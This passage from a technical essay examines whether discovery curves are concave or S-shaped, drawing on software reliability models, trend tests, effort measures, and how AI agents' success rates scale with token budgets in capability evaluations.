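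They also tried versions with extra classes of fault that need three or more steps to remove. The estimates from these versions ranged from 70 to 257 remaining bugs without the learning term and from 18 to 27 with it. The learning term made the estimates much more consistent, but consistency among similar models is not evidence that they are right. Only a count of the bugs that people reported after April 2010 could show which estimate was closer.

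## The case for letting the data choose the shape

A discovery curve bends upwards only if the searchers improve faster than they run out of things to find, and nobody knows either rate when a campaign begins. One response is to fit several models with different shapes to the record and keep the one that performs best. Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022), in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, recommend this for open-source projects, where the usual assumptions are doubtful. This approach works only if the record contains enough findings to distinguish the shapes, and elicitation records are often short.

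### Families that contain both shapes

An evaluator can avoid choosing between a concave and an S-shaped curve in advance by fitting a formula that can take either shape. The Weibull model is S-shaped only when c exceeds 1, and the inflection S-shaped model only when β exceeds 1. At c = 1, the Weibull model is the exponential model. The Weibull model's rate per remaining finding is h(t) = cb^c t^(c−1), so at c = 2 the rate doubles every time total effort doubles, without limit. In the inflection model, the rate levels off.

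The names of these models can mislead. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Ullah, Morisio and Vetro', 2013) lists the inflection model as S-shaped, while Mičko and colleagues list the same formula as concave, under the name Hossain-Dahiya. Both papers list the Weibull model as concave, though it need not be. When a flexible model wins a comparison, only the fitted c or β shows whether its curve is concave or S-shaped, and neither paper tabulates those values.

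Neither family includes the delayed S-shaped model. *Inference in nonhomogeneous Poisson process models, with applications to software reliability* (Jean, 1998) classes it as a gamma model, because its slope is proportional to a gamma density. A family with a slope proportional to t^(k−1)e^(−bt) includes the exponential model at k = 1 and the delayed S-shaped model at k = 2.

These families also allow different S shapes. The Weibull curve can be steepest at any point up to 63% of the total and the inflection curve at any point up to 50%, while the delayed curve is always steepest at 26%. Deciding that a record is S-shaped therefore doesn't settle which curve to fit.

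### Comparing fits and forecasts

A flexible model always fits at least as closely as a simpler model that it contains, so closeness of fit alone is an unfair test. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) corrects for this by charging for each quantity that the analyst estimates from the record:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of estimated quantities and L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed record under the fitted model. Lower values are better. An extra quantity lowers the value only if it raises ln L by more than 1. Even when the exponential model is exactly right, random scatter gives the Weibull model a lower value in about 16% of long records.

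The other common method is to hold back the end of the record, fit the models to the rest, and see which one forecasts best. Nafreen and Fiondella used both methods on their nineteen-week record, holding back the last two weeks. One model had the lowest AIC and another had the smallest forecast error. They leave the choice in such cases to the analyst, who should consider the amount of data, the stage of testing and how far ahead the forecast has to reach.

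The same conflict appears in the invented six-week log, in which the team made 1, 2, 4, 3, 2 and 1 findings.

| Model | AIC above the lowest | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed S-shaped | 0 | 17 |
| Weibull, with c about 2.2 | 1.2 | 13.5 |
| Exponential | 2.1 | 170 |

A gap of 2.1 means the log is nearly three times as likely under the delayed model as under the exponential one. That is weak evidence for choosing between an estimate of four remaining findings and an estimate of more than 150.

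Holding back weeks 5 and 6 reverses the ranking. The best exponential fit to the first four weeks is a straight line, which predicts five more findings in the next two weeks. The delayed model predicts nearly seven, and the team made three. Neither forecast is good, but the exponential model's is closer. With so few findings, the ranking depends on how the analyst compares the models.

### Comparisons on software records

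Ullah and colleagues ran a large comparison of this kind on 50 records. They took 38 from earlier publications, including Wood's four Tandem releases, and collected 12 from the bug tracker for two Apache projects. (They count only the 38 in their introduction.) Twenty-two of the 50 records come from system testing, ten from software in use, and eighteen from open-source projects.

They fitted eight models to the first two-thirds of each record and forecast the rest. A fit was good if R², the share of the variation in the cumulative count that the curve accounts for, was above 0.9. They judged forecasts by two criteria, an average deviation below 10% and a predicted final count within 10% of the true one. The table shows how often each model had both a good fit and a good forecast of the final count. "Industrial" covers both system testing and software in use.

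| Model | Records it could fit (of 50) | Good fit and final count within 10%, industrial (of 32) | The same, open source (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musa-Okumoto | 50 | 17 | 1 |
| Inflection S-shaped | 49 | 14 | 7 |
| Exponential | 47 | 9 | 6 |
| Delayed S-shaped | 45 | 5 | 1 |
| Logistic | 44 | 10 | 5 |
| Yamada exponential | 41 | 5 | 6 |
| Gompertz | 33 | 5 | 8 |
| Weibull | 27 | 1 | 2 |

The logistic and Gompertz models are S-shaped growth curves, and the Yamada exponential model is a concave curve that allows testing effort to taper off.

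Musa-Okumoto and the inflection model did best on industrial records, with the inflection model slightly ahead on average deviation (21 records against 20). On open-source records, Gompertz came first and the inflection model second. Ullah and colleagues suggest that users of open-source software may be slow to react to a new release, which would delay the first reports. They also warn that the open-source records mix testing with ordinary use, so the contrast may have another cause. The eighteen records come from only four projects, so they amount to fewer than eighteen independent tests.

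The inflection model's results are the best evidence here for letting the data choose the shape. It was the only model among the top two in both groups, and it forecast the final count to within 10% in 21 of the 50 records, more than any other. But the extra quantity that makes a model flexible helps only if it can be estimated from the record. The Weibull model is just as flexible and did worst of all, and its fitting procedure failed to converge on 23 of the 50 records, including nine of the ten from software in use.

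A close fit was a poor guide to how well a model would forecast. The Musa-Okumoto model fitted every complete record with an R² above 0.9, but it met the standard for fit and final count in only 18 of the 50. It tended to forecast too many faults on the open-source records, which can easily happen with a curve that has no ceiling.

An R² above 0.9 is easy to achieve, because cumulative counts can only rise and almost any rising curve will fit them closely. The nearly straight exponential fit to the invented log has an R² of about 0.95, even though it estimates a total of 170. The 10% standard for the final count is also lenient if the goal is to predict how many faults remain. If testers have already found 90 of 100 faults, a forecast that they will find no more passes.

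Two decades earlier, Malaiya, Karunanithi and Verma (1992) had reached a similar conclusion about the delayed S-shaped model in *Predictability of software-reliability models*. They measured each model's average error throughout testing and its tendency to predict too many or too few faults. The logarithmic model predicted well on most of their data sets. The delayed S-shaped model fitted some data sets well but generally predicted poorly. Their data covered large and small projects from diverse sources, so this result counts against the student-compiler studies, where S-shaped models gave more accurate estimates.

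The study by Mičko and colleagues is larger but less useful for choosing a shape. They fitted nine models to 88 open-source projects with a total of 383,788 defects. The delayed model had the lowest average R², at 0.896, compared with 0.935 for the exponential model and 0.976 for the Weibull model. The Weibull model includes the exponential model as a special case, so its better fit is expected. The delayed model's results also varied a lot by kind of software, and it had a higher average R² than the exponential model in four of the eight kinds.

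They found no significant differences in AIC, but their test pooled the models' AIC values across all the projects. AIC depends heavily on the size of a record, so differences between projects could easily hide one model's consistent advantage within each project. They also tested only fit, and they acknowledge that a model that fits well can predict badly. For individual releases, they had to leave out those with fewer than 20 faults because they could not estimate the models' parameters. Many elicitation campaigns would fall below that limit.

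### A simpler question for short records

With few findings, it may be better to ask only whether the discovery rate has been rising or falling. The Laplace trend test does this by comparing the average time of the findings with the midpoint of the campaign. If the campaign has lasted for effort T and produced n findings, the test statistic is

u = (mean finding time − T/2)/(T/√(12n))

Lindqvist (2014) explains in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis* that the test starts from the hypothesis of a constant rate. Findings are then equally likely to occur at any point in the campaign, so their average time should be close to T/2. The denominator of u is the standard deviation of that average. If the rate were constant, u would fall below −1.645 about 5% of the time, so a value that low suggests a falling rate, as on a concave curve. A value above 1.645 suggests a rising rate, as on the early part of an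 S-shaped curve.

Gaudoin (1992), in *Optimal properties of the Laplace trend test for soft-reliability models*, proves that the test is optimal for several standard models. For the exponential model, this is because the likelihood depends on the finding times only through their sum once n is known, so their average contains all the information about b. The average does not contain all the information about a curve that rises and then falls, because early and late findings can balance around the midpoint.

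Kanoun and Laprie's *Software Reliability Trend Analyses* addresses this problem by distinguishing growth over a whole interval from local changes in trend. An evaluator can look for local changes by recalculating u as the record grows. In the invented log, with each finding placed in the middle of its week, u is 1.3 after week 3, 1.1 after week 4, 0.6 after week 5 and −0.1 after week 6. An S-shaped curve should produce this pattern, but none of the values is significant, and the final one does not show the slow start.

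Trends can also guide the choice of model. A clearly negative u from the start favours a concave curve, and a u that rises and then falls favours an S-shaped one. While u is still positive, the exponential model cannot estimate a total.

### When the exponential model gives no total

Maximum likelihood, the usual method of fitting, chooses the values that make the record most probable. For the exponential model, Jean's derivation reduces the problem to one equation for b:

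1/(bT) − 1/(e^(bT) − 1) = (mean finding time)/T

The left side is the average finding time that the model predicts, as a share of the campaign. It is close to one half when b is close to zero and falls towards zero as b grows. A positive b therefore exists only if the mean finding time is before the midpoint, which means u is negative. Otherwise the best exponential fit is a straight line with no finite total.

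The invented log barely satisfies this condition, because its mean finding time is 2.96 weeks and the midpoint is 3. The exponential model gives a total of 170, but it would have given no finite total if one of the week 3 findings had come a week later.

The delayed model gives a finite total as long as the mean finding time is before two-thirds of T, which means u is below √(n/3). With 12 findings, for example, the limit is u = 2. When u is between zero and this limit, the delayed model gives a finite total but the exponential model does not.

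A fit that gives no finite total is not a sign that the curve is S-shaped. To show why, Jean simulated 2,000 records from a true exponential model in each of ten situations and counted how often this happened.

| Expected total | No finite total when half has been found | No finite total when 90% has been found |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 29% | 1.2% |
| 25 | 26% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 17% | 0% |
| 100 | 8% | 0% |
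| 200 | 2% | 0% |

A team that has found about half of 20 reachable tasks would therefore get no estimate of the total about a quarter of the time, even if the exponential model were exactly right.

Jean also gives an example from a word-processing system with 278 recorded failures. The exponential fit to the first 22 failures, which cover less than 2% of the running time, gives a meaningless total of minus 6. The fit to the whole record gives 402, with a 95% confidence interval from 326 to 494. The early failures seemed to be speeding up, since the 95% interval for b lay just below zero, but that trend was a poor guide to the rest of the record.

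### How often the test would detect an S

The opposite mistake is to miss an S-shaped curve that is really there. If the delayed model is true and x stands for bT, the expected mean finding time as a share of T is

(2 − (x² + 2x + 2)e^(−x))/(x(1 − (1 + x)e^(−x)))

This starts at two-thirds and falls as the campaign goes on. Substituting it into the formula for u gives the number of findings the test needs. The last column of the table uses a normal approximation.

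| Share of the total found | Expected mean finding time | Findings needed for an expected u of 1.645 | Chance that ten findings give u above 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 67% of T | about 8 | 59% |
| 26% (steepest point) | 61% of T | about 20 | 30% |
| 50% | 57% of T | about 54 | 14% |
| 75% | 50% of T | no number is enough | 3% |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because an expected u of 1.645 gives only about an even chance of a significant result. For a four-in-five chance, the team would need about 16 findings very early in the search or about 40 at the steepest point.

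The test is strongest when only a small share of the total has been found, but a team with a short list of tasks never has ten findings that early. On a list of 24 tasks, ten findings are at least 42% of the total, and the test then has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a delayed S. Beyond about 75%, the long slowdown outweighs the slow start. The expected u is then negative, so the test is more likely to indicate a falling rate than a rising one.

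### What ten findings can show

With ten findings, u is significant only if their mean time is before 35% or after 65% of the campaign. A mean before 35% is good evidence against a constant or rising rate. If discoveries follow an exponential curve, this result would occur about 63% of the time when 90% of the total has been found, but only about 15% of the time when half has been found. Ten findings can therefore reveal a concave curve when the search is nearly exhausted. They cannot rule out a slow start, because a delayed S-shaped curve with 90% found would also give a significantly negative u about one time in six.

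A significantly positive u suggests that the rate has been rising. With ten findings, u reaches significance when the mean finding time is 65% of the campaign. At that point, the delayed model's estimated total is already nearly 300, and past 67% the model has no finite estimate. So when ten findings are enough to show a rising rate, they are almost useless for estimating how many remain. With eight findings or fewer, a significant rise always means that even the delayed model has no finite estimate.

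Most records of ten findings will fall between these limits, so they will be compatible with a concave curve, a straight line and an S-shaped curve, and the AIC is unlikely to distinguish between them. Suppose the delayed model is true, only ten tasks are within reach, and the team continues until it has solved them all. Even with this complete record, the delayed model's expected advantage over the exponential model is less than three AIC points.

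Searching for longer does not solve the problem when there are few findings in total, because the team runs out of new ones. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) proves a version of this limit for the exponential model, whose estimates do not converge to the true values however long the observation period becomes.

Running more campaigns could help when extending a single campaign cannot. An evaluator can calculate u separately for each campaign, add the values and divide by the square root of the number of campaigns. Four campaigns with ten findings each, all at the steepest point of a delayed S, would give a significant result about 80% of the time. This assumes that every campaign starts slowly, but later ones may not if evaluators apply what they learned from earlier models.

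## Whether the slow start comes from how effort is counted

A discovery curve can start slowly because few people were searching at first. Test teams often take weeks to reach full strength, so the early weeks yield little even if each hour of work is as productive as later hours. Defenders of concave curves suspect that many S shapes come from plotting findings against calendar time rather than effort. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* links the S-shaped model to calendar time in general but gives no data.

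### The same findings on two axes

Let W be cumulative effort, and suppose that findings follow the exponential curve 100(1 − e^(−W)). Suppose also that weekly effort grows steadily, so that W = t²/2 by time t. On the calendar, the findings then follow

m(t) = 100(1 − e^(−t²/2))

This curve is S-shaped. Its slope, 100te^(−t²/2), is zero at the start and peaks at t = 1, when the team has made 39% of the findings (1 − e^(−1/2)). If one unit of t is four weeks, the first twelve weeks look like this:

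| Weeks | Effort | Findings | Findings per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.125 | 11.8 | 94 |
| 3–4 | 0.375 | 27.6 | 74 |
| 5–6 | 0.625 | 28.2 | 45 |
| 7–8 | 0.875 | 18.9 | 22 |
| 9–10 | 1.125 | 9.1 | 8 |
| 11–12 | 1.375 | 3.3 | 2 |

Findings per fortnight more than double before they fall, while findings per unit of effort fall from the start.

Let w(t) be the effort per week and b the constant chance, per unit of effort, of making each remaining finding. The weekly rate per remaining finding is then h(t) = b × w(t). Doubling the staff and doubling their skill have the same effect on h(t), so a plot of findings against calendar time alone cannot show which happened.

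Without a record of effort, someone could attribute the slow start of any S-shaped curve to low early effort. For example, a team of constant skill would produce exactly the delayed S-shaped curve if its effort grew as bt/(1 + bt), where 1 is full effort. For the invented six-week log, effort in week 6 would have to be about four times that in week 1, which the team could check against its timesheets or token counts.

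### Tandem's three measures of testing

According to Lyu's *Software Reliability Theory* (2002), software reliability models used only calendar time until 1975, when John Musa proposed execution time, the processor time a program spends running, as a better measure of how much stress testing puts on the program. Lyu cites several studies in which execution time worked better, but notes that many later models still use calendar time or leave the kind of time unspecified.

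Wood tried measuring testing effort on the Tandem releases in execution hours, calendar weeks and number of test cases. The choice matters for Release 4, for example, because its weekly testing hours varied so much.

| Weeks | Execution hours | Defects found | Defects per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1,393 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 5–8 | 2,888 | 16 | 5.5 |
| 9–12 | 4,502 | 7 | 1.6 |
| 13–16 | 2,225 | 7 | 3.1 |
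| 17–19 | 297 | 3 | 10.1 |

Testers found nearly twice as many defects in the second four weeks as in the first, but they ran the software for twice as long, so the early discovery rate per hour was roughly constant. The high rate in the last row is based on only three defects.

The exponential model's estimates of the total depended heavily on how effort was measured. With effort measured in calendar time, Wood could not get a fit to converge until week 15.

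| Week | Defects found so far | Estimated total, execution hours | Estimated total, calendar weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 39 | 48 | 457 |
| 16 | 39 | 48 | 178 |
| 17 | 41 | 50 | 125 |
| 18 | 42 | 51 | 101 |
| 19 | 42 | 52 | 85 |

The eventual count, including the first year of use, was 51. By the end of week 14, the average defect had turned up only 40% of the way through the execution hours but halfway through the elapsed weeks, which is too late for the exponential model to give a finite total. (Wood fitted the curves by least squares, for which that cut-off is approximate.)

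This comparison is somewhat biased toward execution time. The execution-time estimate was 84 in week 10, so it was stable only later. Wood had also added other test groups' hours to release 4, which could only improve the execution-time fit.

Calendar time can also make a search look finished when it isn't. In the last two weeks of release 4, testers ran the software for 68 hours, compared with 1,618 in the busiest week. The calendar curve had to flatten when testing nearly stopped, and this probably explains part of the drop from 125 to 85. An elicitation team's calendar curve would show the same false plateau if the team moved on to another model.

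Counting test cases did not work well either. For release 3, the total estimated from test cases fell from 204 in week 9 to 132 in week 12, while the total estimated from execution time fell from 107 to 84. The eventual count was 81. Testers had run many short automated tests early on, completing 19% of the test cases in the first 10% of the hours. Counting each of these the same as a day-long test overstated the early effort, which made the early discovery rate look too low. Wood reports similarly poor results for both alternatives on the other releases.

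### Windows flaws against users and against dates

Security flaws in operating systems are a clearer example of how the same data can form curves of two shapes. In *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, Alhazmi and Malaiya argue that a new system attracts little attention at first, more as people install it, and less once a newer system replaces it. The number of known flaws therefore follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against calendar time.

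In *Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Malaiya plots the flaws found in Windows 98 and Windows NT 4.0 against both calendar time and usage. Usage is the number of internet users multiplied by the system's market share, added up month by month. An S-shaped logistic curve fits the calendar plots, and an exponential curve fits the usage plots. The calendar and usage fits give almost the same estimated total for Windows 98, at about 38 and 37 flaws, but different totals for NT 4.0, at 136 and 108.

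All four fits pass a goodness-of-fit test easily, so the test cannot show which axis is right. Usage is also only a rough measure of effort, because most users never look for flaws. These records show that changing the axis can plausibly remove an S-shape, but searchers may still have improved.

### Putting recorded effort into the model

If a team has logged its effort, it can build the log into the discovery curve. Huang and colleagues do this with a testing-effort function, W(t), which gives the cumulative effort spent by each date. They fit it to the effort log and then replace time with effort in the discovery model. For the exponential model, this gives

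m(t) = a(1 − e^(−b(W(t) − W(0))))

They compare several forms of W(t). With an exponential function, effort is greatest at the start and then declines. With a Rayleigh function, weekly effort rises to a peak and then falls, and its early part closely resembles the t²/2 in the example above. Huang and colleagues prefer a logistic function,

W(t) = N/(1 + Ae^(−αt))

where N is the total effort that the project will ever spend and A and α set the timing and speed of the build-up. It behaves much like the Rayleigh function except early in a project, and it fitted the effort logs better on both of the records they examined.

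Since N is finite, the discovery curve levels off below a when plotted against calendar time. If the budget is two units of effort after the start and b is 1, the search will miss 14% of the findings (e^(−2)) however many weeks pass. A plateau in calendar time may therefore simply mean that the budget has run out.

Including effort in both the exponential and the delayed S-shaped models tests the concave explanation. If growing effort is the whole reason for the slow start, the exponential model should then fit at least as well as the S-shaped one. Huang and colleagues ran this comparison on the nineteen-week record of 328 faults and on Tandem's release 1, and the exponential model with logistic effort had the lowest mean squared error on both.

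This only weakly supports the concave side. A trend test on release 1 showed a falling discovery rate throughout, so there was no slow start to explain. On the other record, the rate was roughly steady for the first three-quarters of the time. Mean squared error also measures only how well a curve fits the data, not how well it forecasts. The delayed model did worse, but it assumes testers start with no ability at all, so its result doesn't rule out more modest learning.

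### An hour in week ten may find more

Defenders of S-shaped curves can accept this and still object that counting hours does not equalise skill. Testers may find more in an hour in week ten than in week one because they have learned where to look. Equal amounts of machine time can also involve very different tests. Chen, Mathur and Rego present evidence in *Effect of Testing Techniques on Software Reliability Estimates* that the testing method changes the estimates from Musa's basic execution-time model.

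Wood gives two reasons why discovery could start slowly even when effort is measured in execution time. The first tests may only repeat what developers have already run. Early tests of an application may also expose faults in the operating system, which testers must wait for others to fix. These faults are not counted as defects in the application, although the test hours still count towards its total.

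One remedy is to give less weight to hours that are less likely to find anything. Wood tried this by giving half weight to hours spent on repeat tests, which mostly check that a repair has worked. For release 1, this raised the final estimate from 133 to 159, but the eventual total was 134. Unweighted hours gave the closer estimate there, but the trial does not show that an hour's value stayed constant as testers gained experience.

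A small study of human security testers is a closer comparison with elicitation. In *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues tested OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web application used for practice. They divided the work into eight blocks of about five hours each and found 4, 12, 8, 6, 3, 4, 3 and 3 vulnerabilities. Longer hours cannot explain the rise from 4 to 12, because the blocks were about equally long. Setup or learning might explain it, but so might chance. If each of those sixteen vulnerabilities had been equally likely to be found in either block, the second block would have had at least twelve about 4% of the time.

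Sorrentino and colleagues also recorded how long they used two scanning tools and manual inspection in each block, which came to only 43 minutes in total. Measured against this time, the slow start disappears, with 1.3 vulnerabilities found per minute in the first block and 0.8 in the second. But this time isn't an independent measure of effort, because they timed how long a tool or a repeat of the manual steps took to reach each vulnerability, which leaves out most of the time spent searching without success.

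### Days, hours, runs and tokens

An elicitation team can count its effort in calendar days, evaluator hours, runs or tokens. Tokens are the closest counterpart to execution time, and runs resemble test cases. By analogy with Tandem, runs should be a poor measure of effort when early attempts are short and later ones are long.

The choice of how to count effort matters most when something breaks. Suppose a faulty test harness, the software that connects the model to its tasks, crashes the first 100 runs after 20,000 tokens each. One evaluator spends the rest of the week repairing it. In the second week, two evaluators complete 300 runs of 200,000 tokens each, which produce all the findings.

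| Effort axis | Week 1, harness broken | Week 2, harness repaired | Share of the axis with no findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working days | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Evaluator hours | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| Runs | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Tokens | 2 million | 60 million | 3% |

The repair time counts in full on the first two axes, while the other two count only the failed runs from that period. Plotted against days or hours, the record has a long flat start and looks S-shaped, but it could easily look concave when plotted against tokens. The shape on the token axis depends on how the harness fails. If the fault had made the model loop until it used all 200,000 tokens, the failed runs would have taken up a quarter of that axis.

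Counts of runs and tokens also leave out thinking time. An evaluator who spends two days designing a better scaffold uses almost no tokens, so the resulting gain looks sudden when plotted against tokens but follows a flat stretch when plotted against hours.

The right axis depends on the question. A team deciding whether to continue for another month should probably count evaluator hours, since more repairs and redesigns are likely. Tokens would be more useful for estimating what an outsider with a working harness could find. It is best to log all four and choose the main axis before looking at the curves, so that an evaluator can't pick whichever axis gives the shape they prefer.

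### Telling growing effort from learning

The rate of findings per unit of recorded effort early in the search best distinguishes the two explanations. If only effort is growing, this rate should fall from the start, as it does in the twelve-week example. If effort is constant and the team is learning fast enough to produce the same curve over calendar time, the rate should rise before it falls.

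The first check is to replot the logged discoveries against effort. If the upturn disappears, growing effort is enough to explain it. If it remains, the team may have learned, or may have removed an obstacle such as a broken harness. Some learning could have occurred even if the replotted curve looks concave.

Evaluators could avoid this last problem by saving their setup from week 1 and running it alongside the week 10 setup, using the same model, the same number of tokens and a fresh set of tasks. If the later setup solved more tasks, the search must have become more effective, however many people had joined the team. The tasks need to be fresh because the ones still unsolved in week 10 are mostly hard, and evaluators have already had the chance to adapt the later setup to them.

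## Whether agents' success starts slowly as their compute budget grows

The best-measured curves in AI evaluation show how often agents succeed as evaluators let them use more tokens. The scaffold and instructions stay fixed and every run starts afresh, so the curves describe the agent's search within a run, not learning by evaluators. Any slow start therefore comes from the agent's work on the task.

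These curves are also not quite discovery curves, because they show how the share of successful attempts changes with the budget for each attempt rather than with the effort of a whole campaign.

### Larger budgets on cybersecurity tasks

In March 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, published results from their private cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes attempts of up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI used compaction, which let the models keep track of more history than their context window could hold, and Irregular did something similar. Recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow.

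AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If the gains are equal, each doubling adds 5.4 points. Going from 2 to 4 million tokens then adds 2.7 points per extra million, while going from 25 to 50 million adds 0.2. Equal gains per doubling therefore produce a strongly concave curve when success rate is plotted against tokens.

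Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. This matters a lot for safety, since testing with the smaller budget would have missed these successes. But they are spread over four-fifths of the token range, so they are not a late surge. AISI cautions that its samples are too small for precise success rates and that the curves could shift with more data.

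In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *More compute, more capability* reported how a model's 80% time horizon changes with its token budget. This horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI had previously allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, knowing that this would understate what models can do. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased the strongest models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The horizon grew about sevenfold while the budget grew twentyfold, so this growth was also less than proportional.

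### Other subjects

In AISI's technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit repeatedly within an attempt. In five of the attempts, the researchers told the model whether its answers were correct. They recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score in each attempt, so they could calculate what it would have scored with any lower budget without running the tasks again.

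*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, argues that budget comparisons are most credible when evaluators apply the lower limit to the same finished runs. This method can't show whether an agent would work differently if told it had fewer tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues compared agents' success at each benchmark's usual budget (or the top of the usual range) with their success at the study's own limit. The last column below shows the gain per doubling of the budget.

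| Benchmark | Subject | Increase in token budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
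| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only twelve tasks. On HealthBench, all six models reached a plateau within 16,000 tokens. The plateau doesn't show how the curves began, because a slow start could have occurred within the first few thousand tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

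Other studies also find that gains slow down. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, finds diminishing returns and an eventual plateau among models from every release period it examines. In the joint testing exercise reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), gains slowed markedly after 150,000 tokens. But on a harder benchmark, the success rate had barely reached 5% by then, so success on hard tasks can evidently start slowly even when the overall curve does not.

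### Token minimums

An agent has to read the task, explore the system and carry out the necessary steps, so each task takes some minimum number of tokens. Below that minimum, the chance of success is zero. The concavity proof requires a constant chance of success, so it doesn't apply within a run.

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, is an extreme case. It would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

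AISI also looked at the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. The software tasks came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. The minimum token count rose with the time a human needs for the task, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7–1.0, so a task that takes a human twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

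AISI's examples suggest a steeper rise, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task, whereas an exponent of 1 would give only a sixtyfold increase. AISI lists its paper on this relationship as forthcoming, so the exponent is best treated as provisional. The fewest tokens used in any observed success is also only an upper limit on the true minimum, because another run might succeed with fewer.

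How hard an individual task is for humans does not reliably predict how many tokens it needs. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) finds an exponent of about 0.64 for one model on mathematical problems, though it measures tokens per successful answer, not the minimum needed. On 500 coding tasks, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predict token use. But the overall shape depends on how widely the minimums vary, whether or not anyone can predict them.

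Suppose an agent solves each of N tasks as soon as the budget B reaches that task's minimum, and that the minimums are spread evenly on a log scale from L to U. Between those limits, the number of tasks solved is

N ln(B/L)/ln(U/L)

The slope is N/(B ln(U/L)), which falls as the budget grows. With 100 tasks and minimums from 10,000 to 100 million tokens, every tenfold increase in budget adds 25 tasks. The first 25 take 90,000 tokens beyond the smallest minimum, the next 25 take another 900,000, and the third 25 take another 9 million. The total is flat up to 10,000 tokens, which is only 0.01% of the token axis, and concave from there onwards, even though each task's own curve is flat until it jumps.

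AISI explains its smooth curves in the same way, with each larger budget reaching another portion of the tasks. The growth resembles that of the Musa-Okumoto model, except that it stops when no tasks are left.

A narrower range of minimums would produce a visible S-shaped curve. If the minimums follow a bell curve on the log scale, the total rises fastest at the following points.

| One standard deviation, as a factor | Budget at the steepest point, relative to the median minimum | Share of tasks solved by then |
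|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 78% | 31% |
| 2.7 | 37% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1% |

A benchmark that mixes tasks lasting minutes with tasks lasting days is probably closest to the last row. An elicitation team working on a short list of similar tasks could be closer to the first row, and its curve might be S-shaped even though the benchmark curves look concave.

### How a logarithmic axis changes the shape

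AISI and Irregular plot budgets on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The slope on this axis is the ordinary slope multiplied by the budget, t × m′(t). For the exponential model, which is the standard concave curve, this is abte^(−bt), which rises until t = 1/b and then falls. The curve therefore looks S-shaped on a log axis and is steepest at 63% of its total.

The table shows an exponential curve with b equal to 1 per million tokens.

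| Budget (million tokens) | Success rate | Gain from the last doubling (points) | Gain per million tokens over that doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 11.8% | 5.7 | 91 |
| 0.25 | 22.1% | 10.4 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 17.2 | 69 |
| 1 | 63.2% | 23.9 | 48 |
| 2 | 86.5% | 23.3 | 23 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 11.7 | 6 |

On an exponential curve that levels off, gains per token fall throughout, but gains per doubling of tokens rise and then fall. A chart with a log axis can therefore appear to show a slow start even when gains per token never increased. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), for example, reports that agents at first improve faster than a straight line on a log axis and later improve more slowly. This does not show that the agents' gains per token ever increased, because an exponential curve would produce the same pattern.

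ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gives enough data to check the shape against ordinary time. ByteDance's researchers ran five models on 134 long tasks for 12 hours per run. Individual tasks often had long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the average score rose smoothly and closely followed

S(t) = S_max/(1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S_max is the ceiling and t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of it. The curve is always S-shaped on a log time axis, but against ordinary time it is S-shaped only if β exceeds 1. Solving for β from the average scores at two, four and eight hours gives values between about 0.4 and 0.8 for four of the models, which makes their curves concave, and about 1.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. At that value, any initial steepening would end within a few minutes. This assumes that the formula also holds during the first two hours.

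A concave average doesn't show how individual tasks behave. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, studies a mirror image of this formula, which describes how agents' success falls as tasks get longer in human time. When β is at most 1, the pooled curve can come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, or from tasks whose failure rates rise as the agent works through them. By the same mathematics, average success can follow a concave curve as tokens increase even if success starts slowly on every task.

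On a chart with log scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line. A slope below 1 means diminishing returns, and a slope above 1 means increasing returns. METR (2026) lists power laws and equal gains per doubling as two common patterns.

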